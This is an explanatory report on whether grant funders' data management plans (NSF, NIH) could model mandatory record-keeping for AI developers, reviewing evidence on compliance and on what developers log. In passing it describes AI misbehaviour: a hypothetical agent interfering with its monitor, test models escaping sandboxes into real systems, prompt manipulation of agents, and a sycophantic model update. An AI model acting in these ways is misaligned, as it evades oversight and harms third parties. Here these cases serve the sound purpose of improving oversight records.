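# Data management plans as a model for AI safety record-keeping

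## What is a data management plan, and what would one for AI safety cover?

A data management plan is a short document in which a grant applicant says what data a project will produce and how the researchers will document, store and share them. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government funder of basic research, has required one with every proposal since January 2011. The plan was a document of at most two pages until 27 April 2026, when the NSF replaced it with a web form. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder, has a similar rule.

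AI developers could in principle write data management plans too. A developer would briefly state in advance, on a fixed set of points, which logs, datasets and test results it will keep. These plans might change what developers keep, or they might only add paperwork.

People who investigate a failure can use only what a person or machine recorded at the time. This makes investigations harder for AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps by running code, calling other software or sending messages. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), investigators have to reconstruct an agent's long chain of decisions and actions, whereas for a simpler system they might need only one output. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, warns that manipulated context, such as planted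 text that steers an agent off course, may exist only before or during a run and may be gone after the incident. It therefore recommends collecting whatever survives, including message histories, execution logs and details of the systems the agent was connected to.

### The NSF rule of 2011

NSF officials announced the requirement at a meeting of the National Science Board on 5 May 2010. They presented it as a new way to implement an existing policy, which required grantees to share their data within a reasonable time if the cost was modest. In the agency's press release, *Scientists seeking NSF funding will soon be required to submit data management plans* (2010), acting deputy director Cora Marrett called the plan a first step towards a more comprehensive policy to make data from publicly funded research publicly available. Ed Seidel, who was running the mathematical and physical sciences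 directorate, said that each discipline has its own culture of data sharing and that NSF did not want a one-size-fits-all approach.

Both remarks shaped the rule. It covered proposals submitted or due on or after 18 January 2011. Case Western Reserve University reproduces the original wording in its guidance for applicants: each proposal had to include a supplementary document of no more than two pages, labelled "Data Management Plan", describing how the project would conform to NSF's policy on sharing results. The plan "may include" five topics:

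- the types of data, samples, physical collections, software, curriculum materials and other materials that the project will produce
- the standards for the format and content of data and metadata (descriptions of the data, such as when and how someone collected them)
- policies for access and sharing, with protection for privacy, confidentiality, security and intellectual property
- policies for re-use, redistribution and the making of derivatives
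- plans for archiving the data and preserving access to them

NSF required a plan and set its maximum length, but the word "may" left most of the content to the applicant and to any guidance from the relevant directorate or division.

The plan had some force because applicants had to submit it with their grant proposals. NSF's *Advice to PIs on Data Management Plans* (a PI, or principal investigator, is the scientist who leads a project) warned mathematicians that FastLane, NSF's submission system at the time, would not accept a proposal without one. Outside experts then assessed the plan as part of the proposal, under one or both of NSF's review criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts. An applicant could therefore, in theory, lose a grant because of a bad plan. Whether that ever happened, and whether the plans changed what scientists kept and shared, are questions for the studies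 of the rule's effects.

Applicants could instead file only a statement that no detailed plan was needed, for example because the project would produce no data, as long as they clearly justified it. NSF still allows this under the web form. The option seems sensible for a rule that covers everyone from marine biologists to pure mathematicians, and reviewers can reject the justification.

### What changed in 2026

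On 22 January 2026, NSF rewrote the requirement in its *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2026). The main change is that grantees must now share all data supporting their NSF-funded publications at the time of publication, and must describe and justify any exception in the plan. This deadline leaves much less room for argument than the earlier "within a reasonable time". Duke University Libraries' *Changes to Federal Data Management and Sharing Plans* (2026) adds that the plan, which NSF now calls a data management and sharing plan, becomes a term and condition of the award. A grantee who ignores it would therefore be breaking the terms of the grant.

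The format then changed on 27 April, when the form went live on Research.gov, NSF's grants website. The form varies by directorate, and University of Pittsburgh's *Updates to the Data Management and Sharing Plan (DMSP) Format* (2026) told its researchers that they had to complete it or justify its absence to submit a proposal. Applicants sort their expected data into broad categories (up to four, according to Harvard Medical School) and fill in the same fields for each: limits on access, standards, provenance, archive, release date, length of availability, and the person responsible.

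Some of these fields set requirements that the old five topics did not. According to NSF's guide to the form, *Data Management and Sharing Plan*, applicants must justify any plan to keep data available for less than two years after the project ends. They must also choose a responsible person from a list of the project's senior staff, so they can no longer assign responsibility to the lab as a whole. However, Ferguson reported on 1 May in *What is changing about NSF Data Management and Sharing Plans in 2026?*, a Northeastern University library help page, that most questions were still open text boxes, though tables and checkboxes would probably replace them later. Applicants could write the plan elsewhere and paste it in.

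After the award, NSF relies mostly on reports from the grantees. NSF's *ENG Data Management and Sharing Plan Guidance*, which the engineering directorate last updated in July 2026, requires annual reports to cover progress on data sharing and final reports to document compliance or explain why it did not occur. When the same scientist applies again, reviewers partly judge the new proposal on how the last plan turned out. This gives scientists who depend on successive grants a real incentive to comply, though the consequences come years late and depend on a reviewer checking.

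The rules around the form are about to change again. In a comment letter of 24 November, the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB, 2026) noted that a new *Guidance on Financial Assistance* will replace NSF's current guide. The comment period on the second version closed on 27 November.

NIH went further than NSF in cutting the narrative. Its current data policy dates from 2023 and has not changed, but the plan has. NIH (2026), in *Updated Elements of an NIH Data Management and Sharing Plan*, cut the plan to seven short elements for applications due on or after 25 May 2026. The core is three yes-or-no questions:

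- Will there be "maximum appropriate sharing" of the data underlying publications and other findings?
- Will the sharing happen by the time of publication or, for other findings, by the end of the funded period?
- Will the data stay available for at least as long as the repository or journal requires?

An applicant who answers "no" to any of them has 300 words to give specific reasons. The rest consists of a yes-or-no question on protecting human participants, a table of at most 100 words listing data types and repositories, and two questions for large genomic studies, which together count as one element. Becker Medical Library's *Updated Resources for 2026 NIH Data Management and Sharing Plan Format* points out that the final version also allows "Not Applicable".

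NIH introduced its pilot format for data management and sharing plans to reduce the burden on applicants and make compliance easier to monitor. Its institutes had evaluated more than 1,100 plans since 2023 and found most of them acceptable, either at once or after minor revisions, but many exceeded the recommended length and included unnecessary detail. NIH will consider further changes to the format over the following year, according to its *2026 Pilot Data Management and Sharing Plan Format Available* (2026). Under NIH's later *Implementation Update* (2026), grantees no longer need prior approval to modify a plan and, from 1 October, only report the change in their progress reports.

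MIT Libraries' *Changes Coming to NIH Data Management and Sharing Plans* describes the new page as focusing more on the researcher's commitment than on a detailed explanation. Officials can check many yes-or-no answers quickly, and a "yes" is a clear promise they can hold the researcher to, but it shows almost nothing about how the researcher plans to keep it. Anyone designing a plan for AI developers would face the same choice between clear commitments and detailed explanations, probably with less trust between the two sides.

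### Carrying the plan over to AI

In this report, a safety-data plan is the hypothetical equivalent of a data management plan for AI developers. It would be a short mandatory statement of which safety-relevant records a developer will keep, where, for how long and for whom. A record is evidence created at the time of an event, not a later description of it.

Such records arise at three stages of a model's life. In training, the developer feeds data through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, saving copies called checkpoints along the way. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers record where each part of the training data came from, how they filtered it, and the configuration of the run in enough detail to reproduce it. It also proposes recording human decisions, such as who approved a large training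 run and who waived a rule for a particular data source. In evaluation, testers probe the model for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. The evaluation record consists of what another person would need to check or repeat the test: the tasks, settings, model version, scores and transcripts, which contain the full sequence of the model's inputs, outputs and actions in each run. In deployment, customers use the model, and the records are mostly logs, which a computer system writes automatically with times and identifiers.

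Each of the eight fields on NSF's form has a counterpart of some kind.

| Field on NSF's form | What a grant applicant enters | What an AI developer would enter |
|---|---|---|
| Data or research product category | Each broad kind of data the project will produce | Each broad kind of record: training logs, checkpoints, evaluation records, deployment logs |
| Access policies and limitations | Reasons for not sharing some data, with a justification | Who may read each kind of record, and reasons for withholding it or not keeping it at all |
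| Data standards and metadata | File formats and descriptive standards | A format that ties each record to a model version, its settings and a time |
| Provenance | New data collection, or the name of an existing source | The system or team that produces the record, and whether the developer, a customer or an outside tester holds it |
| Public archiving | The repository that will hold the data | The secure store, and who can alter or delete what is in it |
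| Timeline for public accessibility | The date of release | How soon an investigator could get access after an incident |
| Data availability | How long the data will stay available | The retention period, and which events suspend deletion |
| Accountability | One lead scientist on the project | One named manager with authority over the store |

Most of this applies easily to AI safety, and a few fields would arguably be more useful there than in science. Standards are one example. A scientist can usually work out which experiment a spreadsheet came from, but transcripts are nearly useless without the model version, because developers update their models often and the next version may behave differently. Provenance is harder to record for an AI agent because an agent has many parts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends separate logs for each component, including the filters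 and other software around the model, so that investigators can tell which part contributed to an incident.

The fields on public archiving and public release fit AI safety worst, because NSF's rule aims at sharing finished data. Scientists need the data to write their papers, so the data already exist when the duty to share applies, and the rule has to overcome reluctance to share them. An AI developer, however, can finish and sell a product without ever having saved a particular log. A safety-data plan would therefore have to apply earlier, to whether developers create the records and keep them, and much of what it protected might never become public.

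NSF treats confidentiality as an exception that the applicant must justify. For AI safety records it would often be the norm, with good reason. Transcripts of tests for whether a model helps with biological weapons may contain such help, and deployment logs contain what users typed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists the logging of user data as an open problem because of privacy, and notes that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even after an organisation has replaced names with codes or pooled the data. Some customers also pay for zero data retention, a contract term under which the developer does not store their inputs and outputs after processing them. Grant applicants use the limitations field to justify not sharing data. In a safety-data plan, the field would also have to cover reasons for not keeping data, some of which would be good.

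Confidentiality also weakens enforcement. Only people with access can check whether a developer has kept the transcripts it promised to store securely. By contrast, any reader of a scientific paper can check whether its dataset is in the public repository as promised, and rivals have a strong motive to do so. Because NSF aims to make data public, outsiders do some of the enforcement. A safety-data plan would have to replace them with inspectors, auditors or staff willing to speak up.

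A plan for AI safety would also need to specify which records it covers, because nobody could check a developer's promise to keep "all relevant records". The data behind a journal article are limited to whatever its claims rest on, but an agent's activity has no such natural limit. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that a deployer, the organisation that puts a system to use, may be unable to monitor the context that users supply, and that systems made of several agents are even harder to document.

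### Plan, record, report and audit

People use these four words loosely, and a debate about paperwork goes wrong quickly when they do. An invented case keeps them apart.

Suppose a developer is about to release a coding agent and needs to find out whether it will ever try to switch off the software that monitors it. Before testing starts, the developer writes a data management plan, which says that it will keep the full transcript of every run, with the model version and settings, for three years in a store that the testing team cannot edit. The testers then run the agent 500 times, and the saved transcripts are the records. A month later the developer publishes a report stating that the agent interfered with its monitor in 3 of 460 runs. Finally, an outside examiner audits the records, finds 500 transcripts, and asks about the 40 runs missing from the report. The testers explain that they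 left those runs out because the test software crashed. The examiner reads the 40 transcripts to see whether the agent caused any of the crashes.

If the testers had deleted the 40 crashed runs, the examiner would have had a report, 460 transcripts that agreed with it, and no sign that anything was missing. An audit can only be as good as the records it draws on, so *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) asks for raw material at each stage of a model's life: logs of what the developer filtered out of the training data, the version history of training code, and, for testing before release, raw logs of testers' attacks and the model's responses. It lists the logs of attacks and responses under "Unredacted Red Teaming Reports" (red teaming means testing a system by attacking it), which shows how easily the word "report" can blur the difference between a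 report and the records behind it.

The case also shows how to tell whether a plan has had any effect. Suppose this developer had always kept the transcripts of scored runs and deleted those of crashed ones. If the plan requirement leads it to keep all 500 transcripts, the extra 40 are added records, meaning records the developer would not have kept without a requirement. If it instead files a plan promising to keep "transcripts of all scored runs", it has met the rule, but its archive is the same as it would have been without the rule. This is usually called paper compliance, which means producing the required document without changing practice.

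A regulator can count the plans developers file, but it is much harder to count the extra records they keep as a result. The regulator would need to know what each developer kept before the rule, or find similar developers the rule did not cover. Not every extra record is useful, either. A developer could triple its archive with routine server logs and be no easier to investigate. The useful records are those that would let someone outside the testing team discover that a report was wrong, or work out why an agent did what it did.

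### Earlier proposals

A limited search found no proposal for a short, mandatory plan of this kind for AI developers, though it could easily have missed one. It did find a good deal of writing about the records themselves. As early as January 2024, *Visibility into AI Agents* defined activity logs as records of certain inputs and outputs of an agent, and said they could help investigators trace the source of a harm.

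The nearest match is *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, which recommends that developers and deployers store complete activity logs by default for an initial period and extend that period if an incident needs further investigation. They could keep logs for longer from the start where agents work in settings in which incidents are more likely or could be more severe. This would fill in the data availability row of the table above fairly well. But it is advice about a practice, and nobody would have to declare that practice in advance or give the declaration to an outsider, so a developer could quietly choose a shorter period without breaking a commitment.

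European Union law already comes close to requiring such a plan. The AI Act requires automatic logging in systems it classes as high-risk, and *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) interprets the Act's record-keeping duties as including documentation of retention and deletion policies. A developer that has written such a policy has drafted much of a safety-data plan, though it may not yet have shown the draft to anyone who could object to it.

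## Did research funders' plans change what was kept and shared?

Researchers have read several thousand data management plans, mostly from American universities, but very few of those researchers then looked for the data. So there is decent evidence on what applicants promise, much less on what they do afterwards, and almost none on whether a plan ever led a scientist to keep something they would otherwise have thrown away.

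### Searching for the promised data

For *Water, Water, Everywhere* (PLOS ONE, 2016), Van Tuyl and Whitmire did look for the data, and later critics of plans rely heavily on their result. They started with 91 NSF projects at Oregon State University that began between January 2011, when the rule took effect, and the end of 2013. The university's grants office could supply plans for only 33. Eight of those were for things such as workshops and equipment, with no data to share, which left 25 projects.

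For each project they looked first where the scientist had planned to put the data. If nothing was there, they tried NSF's web page for the award, then the websites of the scientist and the project, and finally DataCite, an index of datasets with permanent identifiers. They gave whatever they found 0, 1 or 2 points on each of four criteria, for a maximum of 8:

- discoverable: a stranger can find the complete dataset through a search
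- accessible: anyone can open it without a subscription or special permission
- transparent: documentation comes with the data and explains such things as column headings and units
- actionable: the files work in ordinary analysis software, so a table locked in a PDF earns nothing

Nineteen of the 25 projects scored zero. The other six scored 2, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8, so the scientists who shared at all mostly did it well. The project that scored 2 had its data under embargo. Ten scientists had planned to use a personal or project website, and the data was on such a site in two cases.

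Van Tuyl and Whitmire concluded that writing a plan has "very little bearing on whether or how datasets are shared". Their study cannot show that, because every project in it had a plan. Six of the 25 projects shared data. If only two would have done so without the rule requiring a plan, the rule tripled sharing, but if all six would have, it had no effect. The sample is also small, so even if the projects were a random draw, the 95% confidence interval for the share with findable data would run from about 9% to 45%.

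A scientist could also score zero without refusing to share data. Four had planned to share data on request, which the scale counts as a failure, so they could have scored zero even if they fulfilled every request. And 15 of the 25 projects had end dates within a year of the search, when many scientists are still writing their papers. Van Tuyl and Whitmire reply that recent projects were no worse at sharing, since seven of the eight with data had ended within the past year. But their results list only six projects with data, so one of the counts must be wrong.

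They also scored 104 journal articles by Oregon State researchers with NSF funding, and 55 of them (53%) got zero, compared with 76% of the projects. Their explanation is that an article comes with a limited set of data, whereas a scientist with a whole project's data has to decide what to share.

A smaller, later search was more successful. In *Pathways to Data*, Bennett, Sutherland and colleagues traced the data from 14 NSF projects whose plans, dated 2014 to 2020, were public on DMPTool, a free website for writing them. They often found that the scientists had deposited data, but the plans were a poor guide to where. In one plan, the researcher promised only to use an email list, social media and publications. By reading the project's papers, the team found one dataset on Dropbox, another in a national archive of genetic sequences, and code, processed data and metadata on GitHub, a commercial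 site for storing code. They also had the accession number of a dataset in a federal environmental archive, but could not find it.

Scientists who make their plans public are probably keener on sharing than most, and the team could not confirm that the public versions matched what NSF received. Even so, the result casts some doubt on the zeros from Oregon. The Oregon search did not include reading each project's papers for links, which is how Bennett and colleagues found data that the plan gave no hint of. But if scientists deposit data in places they never planned to use, something other than the plan is probably prompting them, such as a journal's rules or the habits of their field.

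### What applicants wrote

Most studies examine only the text of the plans. *Using Data Management Plans to Explore Variability in Research Data Management Practices* (Parham, Carlson and colleagues, 2016) has the broadest sample. It reports on 500 plans from funded NSF proposals, 100 from each of five universities, scored for a project called DART. In 465 of them, the scientists expected to produce data. About half of those plans fully explained how the data would become public, but 57% did not address metadata, 56% gave no terms for re-use, and nearly one in ten did not describe the data at all.

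The fields differed a lot. Three quarters of the biologists named a data centre or repository, usually a well-established one such as GenBank. Computer scientists most often chose a personal website (44%), and 15% did not describe their data at all. All the applicants faced the same basic rule, so the gap probably reflects what each field already had in place. As Parham and colleagues caution, every study of this kind relies on proposals written to win money, and applicants may describe what they think the funder wants to read.

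Bishoff and Johnston (2015), in *Approaches to Data Sharing*, asked scientists at the University of Minnesota for the data management plans behind their NSF grants and received 182, or 41% of the total. Of these, 96% mentioned sharing, but Smale, Unsworth and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of the History, Advocacy and Efficacy of Data Management Plans*, point out that the great majority relied on poor methods, such as personal websites, conference talks, copies on request or just "publishing". The scientists who volunteered their plans presumably had better ones than the 59% who sent nothing.

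Applicants would take more care if a weak plan could lose them the grant. To test whether plans affected funding, Krogman, Mischo and colleagues (2015), in *An analysis of data management plans in University of Illinois*, examined 1,260 plans from funded and unfunded NSF proposals submitted between July 2011 and November 2013. Bishoff and Johnston report that the storage and sharing methods in a plan had no correlation with whether NSF funded the proposal. Reviewers may still have responded to how well applicants explained their methods, which this comparison doesn't measure. But the result gives no sign that reviewers used the power the rule gave them. All the other results from NSF grants may therefore show only what happens when a funder demands a plan and then does little with it, which is a weaker finding than that planning does not work.

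The worst plans in this literature come from Australia, where no major funder required them and some universities did so themselves. Smale and colleagues scored 813 plans from one such university. For digital data, a plan could earn one point each for:

- a general location, such as a laboratory's server
- the specific address of that server
- who would have access, and how the researchers would restrict it
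- any mention of how long they would keep the data
- any mention of what would happen to the data after that

88% of the plans earned no points. Only 3% gave enough information for an outsider to find all of a project's data, and more than half left it unclear whether the project would produce digital data, physical material or both. The fourth criterion, stating a retention period, is the most relevant here because a retention period would be the core of any safety-data plan. Most of these researchers did not mention one for their digital data, even though a passing remark would have earned the point.

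This is paper compliance on a large scale, but at a single university, and Smale and colleagues do not claim that it holds elsewhere. Researchers there had little reason to put effort into their plans, since no grant depended on them. Access to some of the university's computing resources did, and the team had to discard another 21 entries that were either tests or attempts to get storage space. Smale and colleagues also report from their own experience that academics paste in large parts of their grant applications or pad their plans with jargon.

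Copied wording can also hide the fact that researchers don't know what they are committing to. In *Untapped Potential*, Carlson describes running the University of Michigan's data repository, Deep Blue Data, and talking to researchers who had named it in their plans. Some of them did not really know what it was or how to put data into it. An official checking those plans would have marked them as good, because funders hope to see a named institutional repository.

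Acker, Struett and colleagues (2026), in *Platformization of research data infrastructure*, examined 976 plans for NSF projects funded between 2011 and 2021 and found a shift over time towards preserving data on company-owned platforms and away from open-source ones. Scientists seem to be choosing the tools they already use. This is a little worrying for preservation, because the survival of the data then depends partly on a company that has made no promise to the funder. The study is limited evidence about the rule, because it covers where scientists intended to put their data, not whether the data got there.

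### After the award

A plan could still be useful after the grant is awarded, as a guide for the project's staff or a list of promises for someone to check, but in most cases nobody seems to open it again.

Carlson searched the proposals for the 744 federal awards that Michigan led in the year to February 2021, using phrases such as "data management", and found plans for only 476. Some of the others may not have needed a plan, but for any that did, the university had no easy way to know what its scientists had promised. The plans are kept inside the full proposals, in a system generally closed to the library staff who could help carry them out. If a scientist revises a plan, the grant file usually still holds the old one. Many plans did not say how long access to the data would be preserved, including NSF plans, where the guidance asks for this. Most of the periods that researchers did give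 were ten years or less.

Neylon's *Building a Culture of Data Sharing* followed seven projects funded by Canada's International Development Research Centre, on subjects from tobacco economics in Africa to plant collections in Brazil. Each team attended a workshop, made an inventory of its data and then wrote a plan. The teams liked the inventory, a simple form listing each thing the project would produce, its format and size, and any problem with sharing it. Writing the plan was laborious. Most teams found the planning useful but had little use for the document once it was finished, and only two revised it. Those who used the online planning tool submitted the result as a PDF, which suggests that they saw the plan as an assignment to complete.

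Neylon concludes that a plan which a funder demands with the application and then ignores is "at best neutral" and probably counterproductive, because researchers learn to treat data management as a formality. Smale and colleagues worry that people who have completed a plan will believe their data are in good order. Both effects are plausible, but neither study tested for them. All seven of Neylon's teams wrote their plans partway through a project, with advisers available, so Neylon had no team with a neglected plan to compare them with. The evidence that plans often do nothing is much stronger than the evidence that they do harm, which consists mainly of expert opinion and the hours that plans take.

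Oceanography offers a longer view, because NSF's data rules there are older than the plans. *From Sea to Servers*, a doctoral dissertation (Tian 2025), begins its account with the World Ocean Circulation Experiment, an international programme that ran from 1990 to 2002 and required scientists to release data two years after collecting them. NSF's ocean sciences division adopted the two-year limit in the 1990s and still has it. One senior scientist told Tian that sharing had, to their knowledge, always been a requirement. They felt a responsibility to share and tried to put data in the appendices of papers, but were not sure of ever having submitted anything to the national archive, whose system they found "kind of impenetrable". A newer, NSF-sponsored repository has since made submitting data much easier, and many of Tian's other interviewees praised it too.

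So a duty to share, with a clear deadline, had existed for years before 2011, yet even a scientist who took it seriously may never have used the official archive. The last point rests on one person's recollection, but it fits Neylon's finding that his teams had few opinions on how a policy should be worded and many requests for practical help.

Scientists also tend to leave data management until a project is nearly over. *Revising the research data lifecycle* (Tian, Struett and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 379 plans for NSF-funded ocean research and 34 interviews, calls the work "end-loaded". By then, Tian notes, the people who know the data best have often left. This is a serious weakness, because a record written two years after an experiment is partly reconstructed from memory, however neat the file in the repository looks.

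### Evidence that plans help

Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme for 2014 to 2020, tried to avoid some of these problems. It asked for a plan within the first six months of a project, not with the application, and for regular updates after that. This addressed a complaint from three of Neylon's teams, who said they could not have known when they applied what data they would produce.

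Spichtinger, a policy specialist who used to work on open science at the European Commission, surveyed 108 people responsible for data management plans in Horizon 2020 projects. For just under half of the projects, this was their first such plan. 82% of respondents found the plan useful or partly useful, and more than a quarter had received no support in writing it. The survey shows that a mandate can introduce data management plans to people who had not encountered them before. It is weaker evidence that plans improve data, because the respondents were in charge of the plans and could answer "partly useful" without having seen much benefit. It also did not compare teams that updated their plans with teams that let them lapse, so the case for keeping plans updated is sensible but still rests mostly on argument.

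Neylon's pilot had the most encouraging results on actual practice. Most of the teams said they would use similar methods again, and those with little experience reported a substantial improvement in how they backed up and archived their data. By going through the questions, the tobacco project also discovered that some organisations offering it datasets had no clear right to make them public, and a legal research group realised that it should strengthen its consent procedures for interviews. But the improvements are self-reported, and the pilot ended too soon for a final check of the data against the plans. The pilot also combined a workshop, an inventory, a plan and months of attention from a friendly expert, so nobody can say how much the plan contributed.

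There is better evidence that the design of the form affects what people write on it. A health-science university in San Antonio, Texas, scored 358 plans that its researchers submitted from January 2023 to May 2024, under the NIH's current policy. The university had written its own templates for common types of study, with instructions and sample text under each heading. Plans on its template for clinical studies covered 92.5% of the detailed points on the scoring sheet, and those on its template for animal studies covered 84.5%. Plans on the NIH's generic template, which had little beyond headings, covered 75%, and plans with little or no structure covered 43%.

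Researchers chose their own templates, so the more careful researchers may have picked the more detailed ones. The scores measure only completeness, and the Deep Blue Data conversations suggest that sample text helps people write complete plans whether or not they intend to follow them. There seem to be no studies yet of whether the NIH policy has changed what grantees keep or share.

The same university also examined how the NIH responded to incomplete plans. About a fifth of plans lacked at least one of the six required sections, yet the NIH asked a question about data before an award for only 19 of 427 applications (4%). The agency generally asks such questions only about applications it may fund, so the true rate of follow-up is probably higher, but this does not look like close scrutiny.

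Researchers' conduct seems to change when someone checks it. According to Smale and colleagues, the Australian Antarctic science programme considers applicants' record of sharing data when it awards new funding, and this has demonstrably improved how they manage data. Bishoff and Johnston cite work by Vines and others, who compared journals with strict archiving policies to journals with none and found that data were far more likely to be online under the strict policies. The studies of funders' plans lack such a comparison. An author's promise to a journal achieves much less on its own. In another study that Smale and colleagues describe, researchers asked for the data behind ten papers whose authors had all agreed to share, and got one dataset.

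### Sharing, keeping and recording

Nearly all of this evidence concerns sharing. None of these studies measured whether plans led researchers to keep additional records, which is the more important question for AI developers.

Most of these studies could not have done so even with a larger sample. Van Tuyl and Whitmire searched for public data, so a scientist with a well-ordered archive on the laboratory's own server could score zero, as could one who lost everything. Even a perfect 8 would not show that a plan led a scientist to keep more, since scientists need most of their data for their papers anyway. The disappointing results on sharing are therefore poor evidence that a safety-data plan would fail to change what developers log. They are better evidence that people often break promises nobody checks, which is a bad sign for records that outsiders cannot see.

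If funders' rules did add records, they probably did so at the margins, in documentation, backups and longer retention. The improved backups in Neylon's pilot are one hint. Another comes from an oceanographer in Tian's interviews, who had to supply tables for a repository's data dictionary, a file that explains what each variable means. The tables felt "not very useful" to the project itself, so the scientist wrote code to generate them. They count as added records because the team would not have made them for its own purposes. But the repository required them when the scientist deposited the data, and the plan at most led the scientist to deposit there.

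Another of Tian's interviewees intended to have the repository's templates ready before processing any samples next time, and to write up the methods along the way. A requirement that applies at the end of a project would then change what a scientist records during it. A safety-data plan would need to have the same effect, but the evidence for it here is one person's intention.

A data management plan can describe good practice that the funder's rule did not cause. One plan in Tian's collection describes a team on a research ship that catalogued and photographed every sediment core as soon as it came on board, recording the time and full details of the site. The team had developed this routine over three cruises and relied on it for its own analysis and publications, but someone reading only the plan might credit the rule.

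Older plans did govern recording directly. Smale and colleagues trace the term to 1966 and describe plans that engineers and scientists wrote for their own complicated projects. In a 1976 plan for a study of the seabed before offshore drilling, staff had to transfer the data from field forms to punched cards within ten days of delivery, copy the forms onto microfiche and file the originals. The plan set out who did what and by when, because the project would have been chaotic without it. Funders later used the same name for a document mainly about what happens to data at the end of a project.

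Nobody appears to have properly tested the funders' version. A proper test would compare similar projects from before and after the start date in January 2011, and would account for the fact that many journals were tightening their own rules in the same years. It would look inside laboratories as well as in public repositories, and check how long the raw data, notes and failed runs had survived. Smale and colleagues searched the literature and asked around the profession, and found no systematic evidence that completing a plan benefits anyone. Five years later, Tian still described the mandate's effect on scientists' practices as not yet understood. NSF's changes in 2026 allow a new before-and-after comparison, but researchers will need to inspect what laboratories kept under the old rules before the laboratories delete it.

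## What do AI developers record now, and what is lost?

Most studies of the funders' plans could not determine what the plans added, because they lacked data on what scientists kept without them. Studies of a safety-data plan would have the same problem unless someone first finds out what AI developers already keep, and developers publish little about it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* surveyed the published safety frameworks of eleven developers and found that only six explicitly described monitoring what their models produce. The other five, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made commitments without operational detail. The survey covers only what companies publish, so a company with a vague framework may still keep excellent records.

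The incidents of 2026 are more informative, because developers had to search their records and explain what they found. In July, OpenAI disclosed the most serious incident, in which models it was testing broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The table below draws on these disclosures and on what engineers need for their own work. Its last two columns are partly guesswork, and practice surely differs between companies.

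| Stage | Records that arise | Engineers would probably keep | At risk of deletion, sampling or never existing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and filtering | Sources, raw data, filtering code, approvals | The final training set and the code | Rejected data, abandoned collections, reasons for choices |
| Pretraining | Settings, error curves, fault logs, checkpoints | The final model, settings and error curves | Most intermediate checkpoints, failed runs |
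| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, transcripts of attempts, scores, grading code | Tasks, grading code, average scores | Most transcripts, exact times, the state of the machines used |
| Evaluation | Test code, transcripts, scores, network logs | Test code and scores | Crashed runs, network logs, material held by outside testers |
| Use inside the company | Agent sessions, code changes, permissions, alerts | Code changes | The sessions behind the code, dismissed alerts |
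| Public deployment | Prompts, outputs, tool calls, safety flags | Billing data, flagged conversations | Ordinary conversations, anything under zero data retention |

### Building the model

Developers have good reason to keep their training data, since they can reuse much of it for the next model. They have less reason to keep the data they filtered out or datasets they no longer use.

The best-known missing AI records are two collections of books, Books1 and Books2, that OpenAI used in training GPT-3. Authors who are suing the company for copyright infringement allege that the books came from Library Genesis, a pirate library. OpenAI deleted its copies around mid-2022, before the authors sued. It first gave "non-use" as the reason, then argued that its reasons were confidential between it and its lawyers. In November 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to hand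 over internal messages about the deletion.

None of this proves that OpenAI was hiding anything. A company may delete a dataset because it has no further use for it or because it expects a lawsuit, and no one can tell which from the deletion alone. The authors therefore had to fight over messages about the deletion. Those messages would have mattered much less if OpenAI had kept the data, or a dated note explaining why someone deleted them.

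In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Runs can last for months and hardware fails, so engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model from which they can restart. Old checkpoints are large and of little use to them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Saving one copy an hour for 90 days would take more than 4,000 terabytes, not counting the other data needed to resume training. Developers probably keep only a selection.

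If a model turns out to behave badly, someone may want to know when the behavior began. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists comparison with a known good version among the techniques available to an investigator who has the model itself. This technique works only if a known good version still exists.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to score higher. Each attempt leaves a transcript, but engineers need most of these only until they have updated the model. The gap between the records produced and the records kept is probably wider at this stage than at any other.

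Investigators may need these transcripts later. After the Hugging Face incident, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out what outside investigators should be able to do. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, this includes searching the training data to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training. For a more thorough inquiry, METR also suggests removing parts of the data and studying the effect on the model's behaviour, but investigators can do neither if the developer has deleted the data.

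Developers also need to record what they changed between versions. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suggested that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives this as an example of a failure whose cause was not obvious even to the developer, and recommends a change log for every new version, covering the training data, feedback, learning methods and surrounding software. Engineers already track changes to code closely, but it is harder to say whether they track changes in human feedback as carefully.

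### Testing the model

The clearest case of old records proving decisive comes from evaluation. After OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor providing the test environment, had left a connection open.

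The earliest of these incidents happened in April and the review began on 23 July, so the oldest transcripts were at least 84 days old. A 30-day retention period would have erased them. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed the intrusions, so without the transcripts the incidents might never have been discovered.

Keeping a random sample of transcripts would also have worked badly, because a sample that is adequate for estimating an average score is of little use for finding rare events. The three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had kept a random 10% of its transcripts, it would have had a 47% chance of keeping at least one of the six, and a 0.3% chance of keeping at least one from each incident.

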